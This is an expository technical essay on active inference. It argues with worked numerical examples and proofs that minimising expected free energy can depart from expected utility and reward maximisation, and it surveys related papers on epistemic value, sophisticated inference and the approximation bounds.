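Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, give the mathematics behind the claim that no value function could produce the circular parts of walking and writing. They consider a system that moves through its states with some randomness and settles into a stable long-run pattern. They split its average movement into a part that climbs the slope of a function V and a part that circulates along lines where V is constant. The long-run probability of each state is exp(V), so V, which they call value, is again a log probability. The circulating part doesn't change these probabilities, so V can't determine it. They conclude that value functions are "an incomplete specification of policies". An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), supplies the other premise, that under optimal control an agent's states move up the slope of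 a value function.

Suppose an animal moves among four places around a pond. Whether it walks clockwise one place per step, walks anticlockwise or wanders at random, it spends a quarter of its time at each place, so the value of every place is ln 0.25, or −1.39. Rewards for being at particular places also couldn't make it prefer walking round to standing still. Walking round earns an average of the four rewards per step, and the animal would do at least as well by staying at the best place. Friston and colleagues are therefore right about value functions defined on places.

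But a preference distribution over places has the same defect, since it is uniform for all three animals. A prior over moves can pick out the clockwise walker. For example, a prior could give a clockwise step a probability of 0.9, and standing still and an anticlockwise step 0.05 each. If the reward for each move is the logarithm of its probability, a clockwise step earns −0.11 and the other moves earn −3.00. Four clockwise steps earn −0.42 and standing still four times earns −11.98, so an agent that maximises reward walks clockwise. The same method works for any prior over finitely many paths, where the reward for a path is the logarithm of its probability, or minus infinity if the prior rules the path out. The reward on moves would become a reward on states if each state were enlarged to record the last move.

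*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) splits rewards on moves in a similar way. The slope-like part resembles a reward for height gained on a hill. Under certain technical conditions, it gives the same total to all endless paths from the same starting point, so it can't favour one over another. When rewards are on moves, then, only the circulating part, such as a reward for each clockwise step, can guide behaviour. Friston and Ao's value function omits this part.

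Rewards on states may also make animals go in circles, if the states include more than location. A bee that empties each flower it visits has to move on, and if the flowers refill by the time it comes back, its best route is a circuit. The reward is for being at a full flower, so the state has to include how much nectar each flower holds.

Friston and colleagues also say that priors make rotational movements relatively easy to specify and simulate, which may be a good reason to use them. But a prior over the strokes of a handwritten letter contains the same information as a reward for each stroke, because each stroke's reward is the logarithm of its probability.

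## Why expected free energy is not expected utility

An agent that chose by pragmatic value alone would maximise expected utility. Expected free energy adds a term that favours learning. That term changes which actions are best, and some of the resulting behaviour fits no reward function.

### Two readings of one quantity

The agent has a belief Q(s | a) about which hidden state it will be in after action a, and the likelihood p(o | s) gives the probability of each observation in that state. The expected free energy of the action is

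G(a) = Σ Q(s | a) p(o | s) ln [Q(s | a) / P(o, s)]

where the sum runs over states and observations, and P(o, s) extends the preference distribution to hidden states. The most common version assumes that the agent has preferences only about what it observes. It sets P(o, s) = P(o) Q(s | o, a), where Q(s | o, a) is what the agent would believe about the state after seeing o. The formula then splits in two:

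G(a) = −Σ Q(o | a) ln P(o) − Σ Q(o | a) D(Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a))

The first sum is pragmatic value. The second is epistemic value, the average distance between the agent's belief after an observation and its belief before. Both have a minus sign in G, so an agent that minimises G seeks both preferred outcomes and information.

We can also measure information gain from the other side. The amount that an observation tells the agent about the state, on average, equals the amount that the state would tell it about the observation. Writing H for entropy, epistemic value is therefore

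H(Q(o | a)) − Σ Q(s | a) H(p(o | s))

If we put this into the formula for G, the entropy of the forecast combines with pragmatic value to make a divergence:

G(a) = D(Q(o | a) ‖ P(o)) + Σ Q(s | a) H(p(o | s))

The first term is the divergence from preferences. The second, called ambiguity, is how unpredictable observations would still be if the agent knew the state.

Suppose someone thinks the two platforms are equally likely and can read one of two departure boards. The first is right 80% of the time and the second is always right. She doesn't mind which platform a board shows, so P gives each signal 0.5 and pragmatic value is −0.69 for both boards. The first board provides 0.19 nats of information on average (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and the second provides 0.69, so G is 0.50 for the first and 0 for the second. In the other reading, each board shows each platform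 half the time, which matches P, so both divergences are zero. Ambiguity is 0.50 for the first board and 0 for the second, so G is the same as before. She reads the second board because its G is lower.

Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) describe two special cases in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*. If the agent has no preferences, so that ln P is constant, minimising G means choosing the most informative action, which is the aim of Bayesian experimental design. If no action provides any information, minimising G means maximising expected utility, so they conclude that active inference contains expected utility theory as a special case. This is a problem for the claim about reward functions, because when actions do provide information, minimising G can select an action that doesn't maximise expected utility.

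### A diner who prefers the less reliable restaurant

Suppose a diner's preference distribution assigns probability 0.8 to a good meal and 0.2 to a bad one. Restaurant A always serves a good meal, restaurant B serves one 80% of the time, and restaurant C never does. The state is the meal itself, and she observes it exactly, so there is no ambiguity and her expected information gain equals the entropy of her forecast.

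| Restaurant | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always good | −0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| B, good 80% of the time | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C, always bad | −1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |

Her expected log preference favours A, but expected free energy favours B, because B's meals match her preference distribution exactly. In the other reading, B has epistemic value because she doesn't know how the meal will turn out until she tastes it. A has none, because she already knows how its meal will turn out.

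No utility function over meals can make B the best of the three. B is a lottery that gives A's meal 80% of the time and C's meal 20% of the time, so its expected utility must lie between theirs. A is best if she prefers good meals, and C is best if she prefers bad ones. Expected free energy can rank B above both because its divergence term compares the whole forecast with the whole preference distribution, rather than averaging a utility over outcomes.

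The unit of utility, which is arbitrary in expected utility theory, now affects her choice. If we double her utilities, P becomes 0.94 and 0.06, and she goes to A.

One could still reproduce her choice by assigning rewards to the restaurants themselves, with the highest for B. Those rewards would be odd for someone who cares about food, but reinforcement learning allows rewards on actions. The example therefore rules out only utilities defined over outcomes.

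### Where the epistemic term came from

Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015) introduced the split into epistemic and pragmatic value in *Active inference and epistemic value*, where they proposed it as a solution to the problem of when an agent should stop exploring and start using what it knows. An agent that minimises expected free energy explores until there is no more information to gain, and then only pragmatic value guides it. The diner never reaches that point because every meal at B is a new lottery.

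The case for minimising G rested on an argument by contradiction, which *Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2019) restates. The argument starts with a creature that minimises free energy and acts on its beliefs, which must include beliefs about its own future actions. If it did not believe that those actions would minimise free energy, it would infer, and so carry out, actions that don't, which contradicts the assumption that it minimises free energy. Even if we accept this argument, it doesn't establish which formula measures the free energy of a future that the creature hasn't yet observed.

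Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) investigated that question in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* They took the ordinary variational free energy, which compares the agent's belief after an observation with its model, and averaged it over the observations that the agent forecasts. They call the result the free energy of the future:

Σ Q(o, s | a) ln [Q(s | o, a) / P(o, s)]

The free energy of the future differs from G only in the numerator, which has the belief after the observation where G has the belief before it. The difference equals the expected information gain. In their decomposition, the free energy of the future penalises information, much as ordinary variational free energy penalises a belief for moving away from the prior. G rewards information because it is, in effect, the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. They conclude that the epistemic term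 is "present by construction" and doesn't follow from minimising free energy.

They also compare the two quantities with the average surprise of future observations under the agent's preferences. The free energy of the future can't be lower than this average, so lowering it limits surprise. G can't be higher than the average if the agent's inferences are accurate, so an agent can lower G by learning more without becoming any less surprised.

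Whether the free energy of the future penalises information depends on how we extend the preferences to hidden states. If we use the common version, P(o) Q(s | o, a), the belief after the observation, Q(s | o, a), cancels and leaves −Σ Q(o | a) ln P(o), which is just negative pragmatic value. So if we extend free energy into the future in the most direct way, an agent with preferences only about its observations would maximise expected utility, and the diner would eat at A.

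Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement that does have an information term. It is the divergence between the agent's forecast of states and observations and its preferred distribution over both. With the same extension of preferences, this reduces to D(Q(o | a) ‖ P(o)), which is the second reading of G without the ambiguity term. They find it easier to justify because it measures how far the expected future is from the desired one. The diner still chooses B under this measure.

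*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) reaches the free energy of the future by a different route. Kenny points out that the usual derivation of G uses two approximations. The first assumes that an observation leaves the agent's belief about the state unchanged. The second replaces the model's distribution over states given observations with the agent's. Together they make states and observations independent, so the information gain that the derivation is meant to produce would be zero, which Kenny calls "clearly problematic". Without the approximations he gets D(Q(s | a) ‖ P(s)) + H(Q(o | a)), which is lower when observations are predictable. He suggests dropping the entropy and minimising only the divergence.

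Moving between versions of G is also difficult. Some versions give the agent preferences over hidden states, while the common version gives it preferences over observations. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) replace the divergence over states with one over outcomes by assuming that a further divergence is close to zero. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) try to derive four formulations from a single definition. One definition gives all four, but they know of no justification for it, and it restricts what the agent can prefer. For example, if a board is right 80% of the time, the agent can't prefer to see "platform 1" 90% of the time, because no mixture of the two states would produce that signal more than 80% of the time. A second definition has a justification but gives only two of the formulations,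 neither of which is the sum of pragmatic and epistemic value.

Other authors simply define G and use it. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that the two readings are equal but doesn't address the motivation. In a commentary on the 2015 paper, Ortega and Braun (2015) suggest that such information terms can also be interpreted as a penalty on processing information. None of this makes G a bad objective, and Millidge and colleagues say they don't dispute its usefulness. But an agent that minimises G does more than make its preferred observations likely, and the extra part needs its own justification.

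### Paying to look

The diner's behaviour fits a reward on actions. With a hidden state, that way out closes too.

A man who isn't travelling today wonders whether the train leaves from platform 1 or platform 2. He can walk over to a board that is always right, but the walk lowers pragmatic value by 0.5 nats. He will go home afterwards whatever he sees, so the information affects no later choice, and he would not look if he maximised expected utility.

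He can observe three things: nothing, if he doesn't go to the board, or one of the two platform numbers, if he does. Preference probabilities of 0.452, 0.274 and 0.274 give the right penalty for going to the board, because ln 0.452 is 0.5 greater than ln 0.274. If b is his probability for platform 1, the information he gains by looking is the entropy of his belief, −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b).

| Belief in platform 1 | Epistemic value of looking | G if he looks | G if he doesn't | Choice |
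|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.79 | doesn't look |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.79 | looks |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.79 | looks |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.79 | doesn't look |

He looks whenever the entropy is above 0.5, which is when b is roughly between 0.2 and 0.8. People behave a little like this. They will cross the road to find out something that makes no difference to them if they are unsure enough about it.

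### Why no reward function gives the same choices

Let R(s, a, o) be any reward that depends on the true state, the action and the observation. The expected reward of an action is

Σ b(s) Σ p(o | s, a) R(s, a, o)

where b(s) is his belief. The inner sum, over observations, is a number that depends on the state and the action but not on the belief. Call it r(s, a). With two states, the expected reward is

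b r(1, a) + (1 − b) r(2, a)

This is a straight line when plotted against b. The advantage of looking over not looking is the difference between two such lines, so it is also a straight line. The man doesn't look when b is 0.1 or 0.9, so the advantage is zero or less at both. Its value at 0.5 is the average of those two values, so it is also zero or less. But he strictly prefers to look when b is 0.5, so no reward on states, actions and observations produces his choices.

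Letting the reward depend on the next state as well makes no difference, because we can average over the next state too. The agent's choices are optimal only under rewards that leave him indifferent at every belief, and under those rewards the opposite choices would be optimal too.

Wei proves the general fact behind this, which is that the whole objective is concave in the belief. Epistemic value is the entropy of the forecast observations minus the ambiguity. Ambiguity is an average over states, so it is linear in the belief. Pragmatic value is also linear. Entropy is concave, meaning that the entropy of a mixture of two forecasts is at least the average of their entropies. In the man's case, epistemic value is 0.33 at both 0.1 and 0.9 but 0.69 at 0.5, so it is not linear in the belief.

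In ordinary decision problems with hidden states, the best achievable value is convex in the belief, so agents generally do better when they are more certain. Epistemic value is concave in the belief and is largest when the agent knows least. Wei warns that an agent that seeks epistemic value may be "distracted" from its task by the chance to learn. He keeps the mathematics of reward maximisation by defining the reward on the agent's beliefs, but this reward no longer depends only on the world and the agent's actions.

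### What this does to the complete class theorem

Wald's theorem takes a loss function as given, and here we use the pragmatic loss. Looking has a loss of 0.5 whichever platform the train leaves from, and not looking has a loss of 0. Looking is therefore inadmissible, like staying home in the commuter's problem. The theorem doesn't cover inadmissible rules, and no prior over platforms makes looking optimal.

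Friston and colleagues' version of the theorem requires only some pair of a prior and a cost function, so perhaps a different loss would help. To test this, we need to know what the man does at several beliefs. Suppose he starts with an even prior and hears a muffled announcement, which can sound like "one", "two" or nothing in particular. These have probabilities 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5 if the train leaves from platform 1, and 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5 if it leaves from platform 2. His belief in platform 1 becomes 0.9, 0.1 or 0.5 respectively, and he looks at the board only in the last case.

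Now allow any prior and any loss that depends on the state and the act. For each state, take the loss from not looking minus the loss from looking, and multiply it by the prior probability of the state. Call the results x₁ and x₂. The expected advantage of looking is then proportional to

- 9x₁ + x₂ if he heard "one"
- x₁ + 9x₂ if he heard "two"
- x₁ + x₂ if the announcement was unclear

The first two add up to ten times the third. So if looking has no advantage after "one" or after "two", it has none after an unclear announcement. No pair of a prior and a loss makes his rule Bayes-optimal, except in the trivial case where the loss makes him indifferent whatever he hears, like the constant loss that makes every rule optimal.

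An observer who saw the man at only one belief would not notice the problem. If he looks when his belief is 0.5, a reward of 0.69 for looking explains it, since the penalty for the walk is only 0.5. But the same reward would make him look at 0.1, where he doesn't. If the reward can depend on which platform is right, the observer can match the man's epistemic value at two beliefs. The expected reward is then a straight line through 0.33 at 0.1 and 0.69 at 0.5. It predicts both choices correctly, but it reaches 1.06 at 0.9 and wrongly predicts that he looks there. The failure appears only across a range of beliefs, which an experimenter could produce by giving people different amounts of evidence before offering them the chance to look.

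*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* instead supplies the epistemic term through priors that favor informative courses of action. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that are still learning how their world works, and describes the strategy as "we keep the objective and change the model". It adds a prior for each part of the model that needs one. For instance, one prior makes an action more probable the more uncertain the agent is about the state it will lead to.

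These priors are functions of the agent's current beliefs. When the man hears a clear announcement, his belief changes, and so do the priors that depend on it. The prior in Wald's theorem is fixed before any data arrive, and all updating after that follows Bayes' theorem. So the construction puts the epistemic term into something called a prior, but not the kind of prior that the complete class theorem provides.

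According to *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), expected free energy leads to behaviour that is Bayes-optimal in a "dual sense", for both decision theory and experimental design. The man's walk to the board might well be optimal in both senses, but Wald's theorem covers only the decision-theoretic one.

### Information that is worth something to a decision

An ordinary reward function explains why a passenger who wants to catch the train looks at the board. Suppose she loses 1 if she goes to the wrong platform and 0.2 if she checks a board that is always right. Without checking, she would go to the more probable platform, and her expected loss would be the smaller of b and 1 − b. So she checks when b is between 0.2 and 0.8.

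Her choices have the same pattern as the man's, but the proof about straight lines doesn't apply to her because she has a later choice to make. Her expected loss without checking follows one line when she would go to platform 1 and another when she would go to platform 2. The two lines meet in a peak at 0.5, which gives checking its advantage when she is unsure. If we take away her later choice by telling her that the train is cancelled, she stops checking, whereas the man goes on looking. If missing the train becomes twice as bad, she checks whenever b lies between 0.1 and 0.9, while the man's choices stay the same.

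In ordinary decision theory, information therefore has instrumental value, measured by how much it improves the agent's later decisions. Wei uses Ronald Howard's 1966 definition of this value as the amount of reward a decision maker would give up to have the uncertainty resolved, for instance by a clairvoyant. The value is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what it learns, and it is zero when nothing the agent could learn would change its choice. Epistemic value, by contrast, is positive whenever the agent expects to learn something, even if that would not change its choice.

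The two values differ even for a passenger who wants to catch her train. The next table uses the board that is right 80% of the time, with a loss of 1 for choosing the wrong platform.

| Belief in platform 1 | Expected loss without the board | Expected loss with it | Instrumental value | Epistemic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 |
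| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

From 0.8 upwards, checking the board can't improve her choice, because she would do at least as well to go to platform 1 even if it showed platform 2. She would still learn something about the platforms, and an agent with an epistemic term would give up a little expected utility for that.

How active inference compares with reward maximisation depends on the kind of reward maximiser. Sajid and colleagues simulated a mouse in a T-shaped maze over 50 trials. Cheese lies in the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The mouse has two moves and can't leave the left or right arm once it has entered. Its log preferences are 6 for finding the cheese, −6 for choosing the wrong arm and 0 for anything else. An agent that minimised expected free energy visited the cue and then collected the cheese. An agent that maximised information gain visited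 the cue but never went for the cheese. An agent that maximised expected utility was as likely at the start to wait in the centre as to visit the cue. Sajid and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise expected utility behave sub-optimally because they don't seek out informative cues.

But their expected-utility agent scored ten fixed sequences of moves, such as "cue, then left arm" and "cue, then right arm", and none of them was "cue, then whichever arm it indicates". When the mouse doesn't know where the cheese is, any fixed sequence that ends in an arm is as likely to earn −6 as 6, so visiting the cue appears to gain it nothing. But the arm the cue indicates yields the cheese 98% of the time, so following the cue has an expected utility of 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76. An agent that maximised expected utility over conditional plans would therefore visit the cue on every trial, even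 without an epistemic term.

Wei's distinction between open-loop and closed-loop planning applies here. An open-loop planner evaluates future actions as if it would learn nothing along the way, even if it does update its beliefs after every observation. A closed-loop planner takes into account that it will learn more and can act on what it learns. The standard form of expected free energy is open-loop, and its epistemic term partly makes up for ignoring future learning. This justifies the term in practice, because closed-loop planning requires working out the best response to every possible observation, which quickly becomes unmanageable.

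In 2021 Friston and others introduced a "sophisticated" version of expected free energy that plans in a closed loop. Closed-loop planning already accounts for the value of information to later decisions, but, as Wei points out, this version still adds the information gain on top. The agent can therefore gather more information than its task requires, unless its preferences are strong enough to outweigh the information gain.

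## When expected free energy and reward maximisation agree

One can make expected free energy agree with expected reward again by strengthening the agent's preferences, accepting an approximation, letting rewards depend on beliefs, or changing the agent's model of the world. Each method restores part of the equivalence but has a drawback.

### Stronger preferences

The diner preferred restaurant B, where 80% of meals are good, to restaurant A, where all are good, until we doubled her utilities. A's expected free energy is −ln P(good), which is lower than B's once P(good) exceeds about 0.924. P(good) reaches that value when her original utilities are multiplied by about 1.8.

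Raising the factor works because it multiplies utility and leaves information alone. Minimising G is the same as maximising

expected utility + (1/λ) × epistemic value

so epistemic value counts for less as λ grows. With n possible observations, epistemic value can't exceed ln n. An agent that looks one step ahead and minimises G therefore never gives up more than (ln n)/λ of expected utility. For the diner, with two kinds of meal and a factor of 10, that is at most 0.07, while the gap between a good meal and a bad one is worth 1.39.

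However, no finite factor is large enough for every choice. The table shows how strongly she must prefer good meals before she chooses A over rivals of different reliability that take B's place.

| Share of good meals at the rival | P(good) above which she chooses A | Scale factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.800 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.924 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.963 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.9963 | 4.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.9996 | 5.7 |

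If P(good) is less than 1, a restaurant that serves good meals with exactly that frequency has an expected free energy of zero, and she prefers it to A. If P(good) is 1, she prefers A, but every other restaurant has an infinite expected free energy. When A is closed, she can't choose between a restaurant that serves one bad meal in a hundred and one that serves only bad meals. So no single preference distribution over meals reproduces the choices of someone who wants good meals as often as possible.

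Da Costa and colleagues avoid the infinities by asking which actions the agent settles on as λ grows, instead of giving it the distribution at the limit. They prove that, when the agent's inferences are exact, the sequences of actions that minimise expected free energy in this limit are among those that maximise expected reward. If several are equally rewarding, the agent picks the one that maximises the entropy of future states minus the ambiguity of its observations. A lizard with two equally warm rocks nearby would take a route that left it unsure which one it would reach. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open, although entropy measures how hard the future is to predict, not how many choices the lizard will have.

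This first method almost eliminates curiosity. The man who isn't travelling gives up 0.5 to look at the departure board when he is unsure of the platform, but he never does so when the factor λ is above about 1.4. Under one interpretation, λ measures how sensitive a particular person is to reward, in which case a theorist can't simply raise it to make the two theories agree.

The choice of preferences also affects what the agent learns. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares four agents on the same grid navigation task. The agents had either hard or soft goals, with or without intermediate goals. Those with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions moved them around. Adding intermediate goals differs from raising the scale factor, but both favour reward over learning.

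### Plans that can't react

Da Costa and colleagues assume that the agent knows its reward function and how its actions change the state. The standard scheme gives every fixed sequence of actions a score G and a weight of exp(−G), adds up the weights of the sequences that begin with each action, and takes the action with the largest total. In the limit, this maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further.

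Suppose a passenger can take an express, which stops at the north or south end of her town with equal probability, or a bus, which leaves her a long walk from home. From the north end she must turn left to get home, and from the south end right. Getting home is worth 3, the long walk 2 and getting lost 0. Her best plan is to take the express, see where it stops and turn towards home, which is worth 3. The standard scheme doesn't consider that plan, because it compares only fixed sequences of actions. "Express, then left" and "express, then right" each get her home half the time, so each is worth 1.5, and she takes the bus. The scheme lets her revise her plan after each step, but she is already on the bus by the time she can do so.

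If every action had one certain result, she would lose nothing by choosing the whole sequence of actions in advance. Doing so is a mistake when results depend on chance, and an agent that scored fixed sequences by expected reward would make the same mistake.

Adding up weights creates a second problem when the factor is finite. Suppose one action begins a single excellent plan, with G = 1, and another begins five mediocre plans, each with G = 2. With a factor of 1, the weights are 0.37 for the first action and 5 × 0.135 = 0.68 for the second, so the agent takes the second action and misses the best plan. A large enough factor removes this problem, because the best plan's weight then exceeds the sum of the others.

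The remedy for fixed sequences is to plan recursively. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, borrow the word "sophisticated" from economics, where it describes having beliefs about beliefs. Their agent asks "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that". When it can see the state, its expected free energy is

G(a | s) = D(Q(s′ | a, s) ‖ P(s′)) + Σ Q(s′ | a, s) min G(a′ | s′)

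where s′ is the next state and the minimum is over the actions a′ available there. The passenger first works out her best turn at each end of town and then scores the express on the assumption that she will make it. This is backward induction, the method that gave us the lizard's best route to the rock. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit the recursive form coincides with it, and so maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

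The result also holds when states are hidden, again only if the agent's inferences are exact. The algorithm in *Sophisticated Inference* generally doesn't infer exactly, and it explores only futures that are probable enough, to save computation. Da Costa and colleagues say that the reward it collects in practice will depend on the accuracy of its inferences, though they expect it to do far better than the standard scheme on most such tasks.

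Friston and colleagues illustrate the difference with a three-lever game. One outer lever gives a reward and the other a loss, but the player doesn't know which is which and can't switch after choosing an outer lever. The middle lever has no payoff but reveals which outer lever is the good one. Pulling the middle lever and then the outer lever it indicates has a higher expected payoff than any fixed sequence of moves. Friston and colleagues say the game confounds agents that follow Bayesian decision theory because every sequence has the same expected payoff, but that is true only of fixed sequences, as it was for the mouse in the T-shaped maze. Kuhn makes the same objection about the mouse.

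### How good an approximation

Wei measures how well expected free energy approximates closed-loop planning by comparing three agents that all update their beliefs after each observation. The best agent plans in a closed loop, taking into account what it will learn, and a naive agent plans in an open loop. The third agent also plans in an open loop but adds epistemic value to its reward, as the standard form of active inference does.

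Wei first shows that the advantage of closed-loop planning at any step is at most

R √(2I) / (1 − γ)

where R is the largest reward in absolute terms, γ is the discount factor and I is the expected information gain. An agent that expects to learn nothing loses nothing by ignoring future observations, and the more it could learn, the more it might lose. This makes information gain a reasonable thing to add to the naive agent's reward. It is only a ceiling, though, and the man without a train shows that there can be plenty to learn and nothing to gain from it.

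The main theorem concerns regret, the reward that an agent forgoes by not being the best agent. The naive agent's regret is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R I / (1 − γ)²

and the ceiling for the agent that minimises expected free energy is lower by (C + 1) I / (1 − γ). Here ε measures how poor the best agent's actions look by the planner's own estimates, I is the average information gain along the best agent's path, and C limits how much more often the planner reaches any situation than the best agent does. Wei concludes that expected free energy approximates the reward-optimal policy by way of epistemic value.

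The improvement can be small. With γ = 0.9 and R = 5, the coefficient of (C + 1) I falls from 450 to 440. The theorem also compares only upper bounds on regret, so the agent with the higher bound may still have the lower regret. Wei calls the bounds conservative.

The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that preferences are strong enough for the pragmatic value of a new observation to outweigh the epistemic value it uses up, so this method also relies on a large scale factor. The second is that ε is no larger for the curious agent than for the naive one. Wei thinks this is reasonable because curiosity should bring an agent closer to the best one, but it assumes part of what should be proved. The third is that every action yields at least 2 nats of information in every situation the agents reach. Learning which of two platforms is correct yields at most 0.69 nats. Reaching 2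 nats takes at least eight possible states and eight possible observations, and the world must keep producing that much uncertainty at every step. None of the examples with trains, tests or restaurants meets this condition. Wei says that in many problems the uncertainty runs out after a few steps, and that the three agents then differ very little.

The approximation also depends on how the agent represents its forecast. In Wei's version, the agent forecasts each future state separately. If it instead forecasts whole paths through the states, minimising expected free energy becomes a shortcut called QMDP, which plans as though the agent will see every future state and so overestimates how well the agent will do.

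The sophisticated form already plans in a closed loop, so the information gain it adds is unnecessary, and Wei no longer counts this form as an approximation to the best agent. The man without a train has only one decision to make, so planning further ahead changes nothing for him, and he goes to the board under both the standard and sophisticated forms. This is consistent with Da Costa and colleagues' theorem, because the added information gain has a weight of 1/λ and vanishes in their limit.

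### A reward for knowing

No reward on states, actions and observations explains the man's walk to the board, but a reward on beliefs does. If his reward is the information he gains, his choices maximise reward by construction. Engineers already use rewards of this kind in active sensing, where a robot's task may be to explore an area and its reward is the negative entropy of its beliefs.

Active sensing rewards an agent for being certain, while the epistemic value in active inference rewards it for becoming more certain, and this difference matters over time. Suppose one station always uses the same platform and another shuffles its platforms every morning. Someone who has learned the first station's platform gains no more information from its board, but gains up to 0.69 nats a day from the board at the second. An agent that seeks epistemic value therefore prefers the second station, while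 an agent rewarded for certainty has no such reason to go there. Wei points out that the active-sensing reward is convex in the belief, as value is in ordinary problems with hidden states, so it is less likely to distract an agent from its task.

An ordinary reward can also reproduce the man's behaviour if we give him an extra task. At the end, he must report a probability for each platform. We then reveal the true platform and reward him with the logarithm of the probability he gave it. This reward is called the logarithmic score, and its expected value is highest when he reports what he believes. If he thinks platform 1 has a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected score of −0.61, compared with −0.76 for reporting 0.9 and −0.69 for reporting 0.5.

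An honest report has an expected score equal to the negative entropy of his belief. If his belief is 0.5, he expects −0.69 without looking at the board and 0 after looking, so looking is worth 0.69 to him. If his belief is 0.1 or 0.9, looking is worth 0.33. These match the epistemic values calculated earlier, so he will walk to the board in exactly the same cases. José Bernardo's 1979 paper *Expected information as expected utility* makes the general point that choosing an experiment for its expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, in which the scientist's final act is to report a belief.

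The proof that no reward fits the man's choices fails here because, like the passenger who wants to catch her train, he now has a later choice to make. The passenger had one straight line for each platform she could go to, while he has one for each probability he could report, and his lines together trace out the entropy curve.

Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, derive epistemic value in the same way, except that the agent scores its own beliefs, so nobody has to reveal the answer. They stress that this utility of beliefs is "entirely distinct" from the utility of outcomes and assigns value to reducing uncertainty for its own sake.

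The single report works if the platform doesn't change. If the hidden state keeps changing, epistemic value also rewards the agent for having been uncertain before each observation. We could ask the man for a report before and after he looks and pay him for the improvement, but then he would earn the most by understating what he knew before he looked.

Someone who believes that all purposeful behaviour maximises some reward can therefore accommodate the man, since his reward may include a score for knowledge. But this turns an agent that minimises expected free energy into a reward maximiser. The claim that prior beliefs can replace any reward function requires the reverse. For any agent that wants only reward, there must be a prior over outcomes that makes active inference behave the same way. No preference distribution over meals does this for the diner who wants good meals as often as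 possible, because the logarithmic score in expected free energy makes information valuable and she cares only about the meals.

### Curiosity as a prior

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* obtains expected free energy from ordinary variational free energy by adding to the model a prior for the states the agent desires and three epistemic priors. The first epistemic prior weights each plan by exp(H), where H is the entropy of the states the plan leads to. The second weights each state by exp(−H), where H is now the entropy of the observations in that state. The third favours combinations of states and observations that would teach the agent something about how its world works.

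For the diner, the meal is the state and she observes it exactly, so only the first epistemic prior matters. Restaurant A has a weight of 1 because its meals are certain, and B has a weight of exp(0.50), or 1.65. The logarithm of B's weight is the 0.50 that makes its expected free energy zero. If we remove the epistemic prior and keep her forecast accurate, she chooses A when she minimises the same free energy. In this formulation, whether active inference agrees with reward maximisation depends on which priors the designer includes.

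Any cost can be turned into a prior by giving each plan a weight of exp(−cost), and this flexibility is also a weakness. If we reversed the signs of the epistemic priors, the agent would avoid information and still minimise variational free energy just as well. The construction therefore shows that curiosity can be written as inference, but we need a separate argument for having these particular priors. The 2025 paper gives a practical reason for writing curiosity as inference, because a network of simple local computations could then do the planning, stop at any moment and still have a usable answer. The paper did not yet include simulations and described its results as conceptual.

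A different obstacle is the limit, which Champion and colleagues found, on what an agent with unreliable observations can prefer to observe. In their example, each of two states produces its own observation 60% of the time, and the agent prefers the first observation with probability 0.8. If its preferences use the same likelihood as its model of the world, there must be a preferred probability x for the first state such that

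0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8

The only solution is x = 2, which would give the second state a probability of −1, so no distribution over states matches the preference. A match exists only when the preference gives the first observation a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. With more states, the compatible preferences are the mixtures of the observation distributions that the individual states produce.

This conflicts with the first method. A large scale factor requires P to be nearly certain of the best outcome, which is impossible when the senses are unreliable. With the departure board that is right 80% of the time, P can give neither signal a probability above 0.8, so the scaled utilities of the two signals can differ by at most 1.39, however strongly the agent prefers one. A reward attached to the signal therefore has a matching prior only if it is scaled down to fit this limit.

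Preferences over states avoid the constraint, as does any world in which each state produces a distinct observation. The most common version of expected free energy also avoids it, but only because its preferences about hidden states shift with the agent's beliefs about each action. Champion and colleagues stress that the difficulty lies in the derivations, and that working programs can use preferences over states or over observations without trouble, although it isn't always possible to translate one kind of program into the other. They consider preferences over states safer, but an agent may have to learn what the states are, and a designer can hardly specify preferences over states that nobody can yet interpret.

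### Links to economics and other theories of choice

Kuhn tests the claim that active inference includes expected utility theory with a paraglider who must choose between two mountains separated by a chasm. He has a 60% chance of reaching the top of the 1-kilometre mountain and a 40% chance of reaching the top of the 1.5-kilometre one. Otherwise he ends up in the chasm. If the preference distribution treats height as reward, both choices have an expected reward of 0.6 and the same entropy, so they have the same expected free energy at every scale factor and the active inference agent is indifferent. A cautious paraglider whose utility is the square root of the height has an expected utility of 0.6 for the lower mountain and 0.49 for the higher, so he chooses the lower one.

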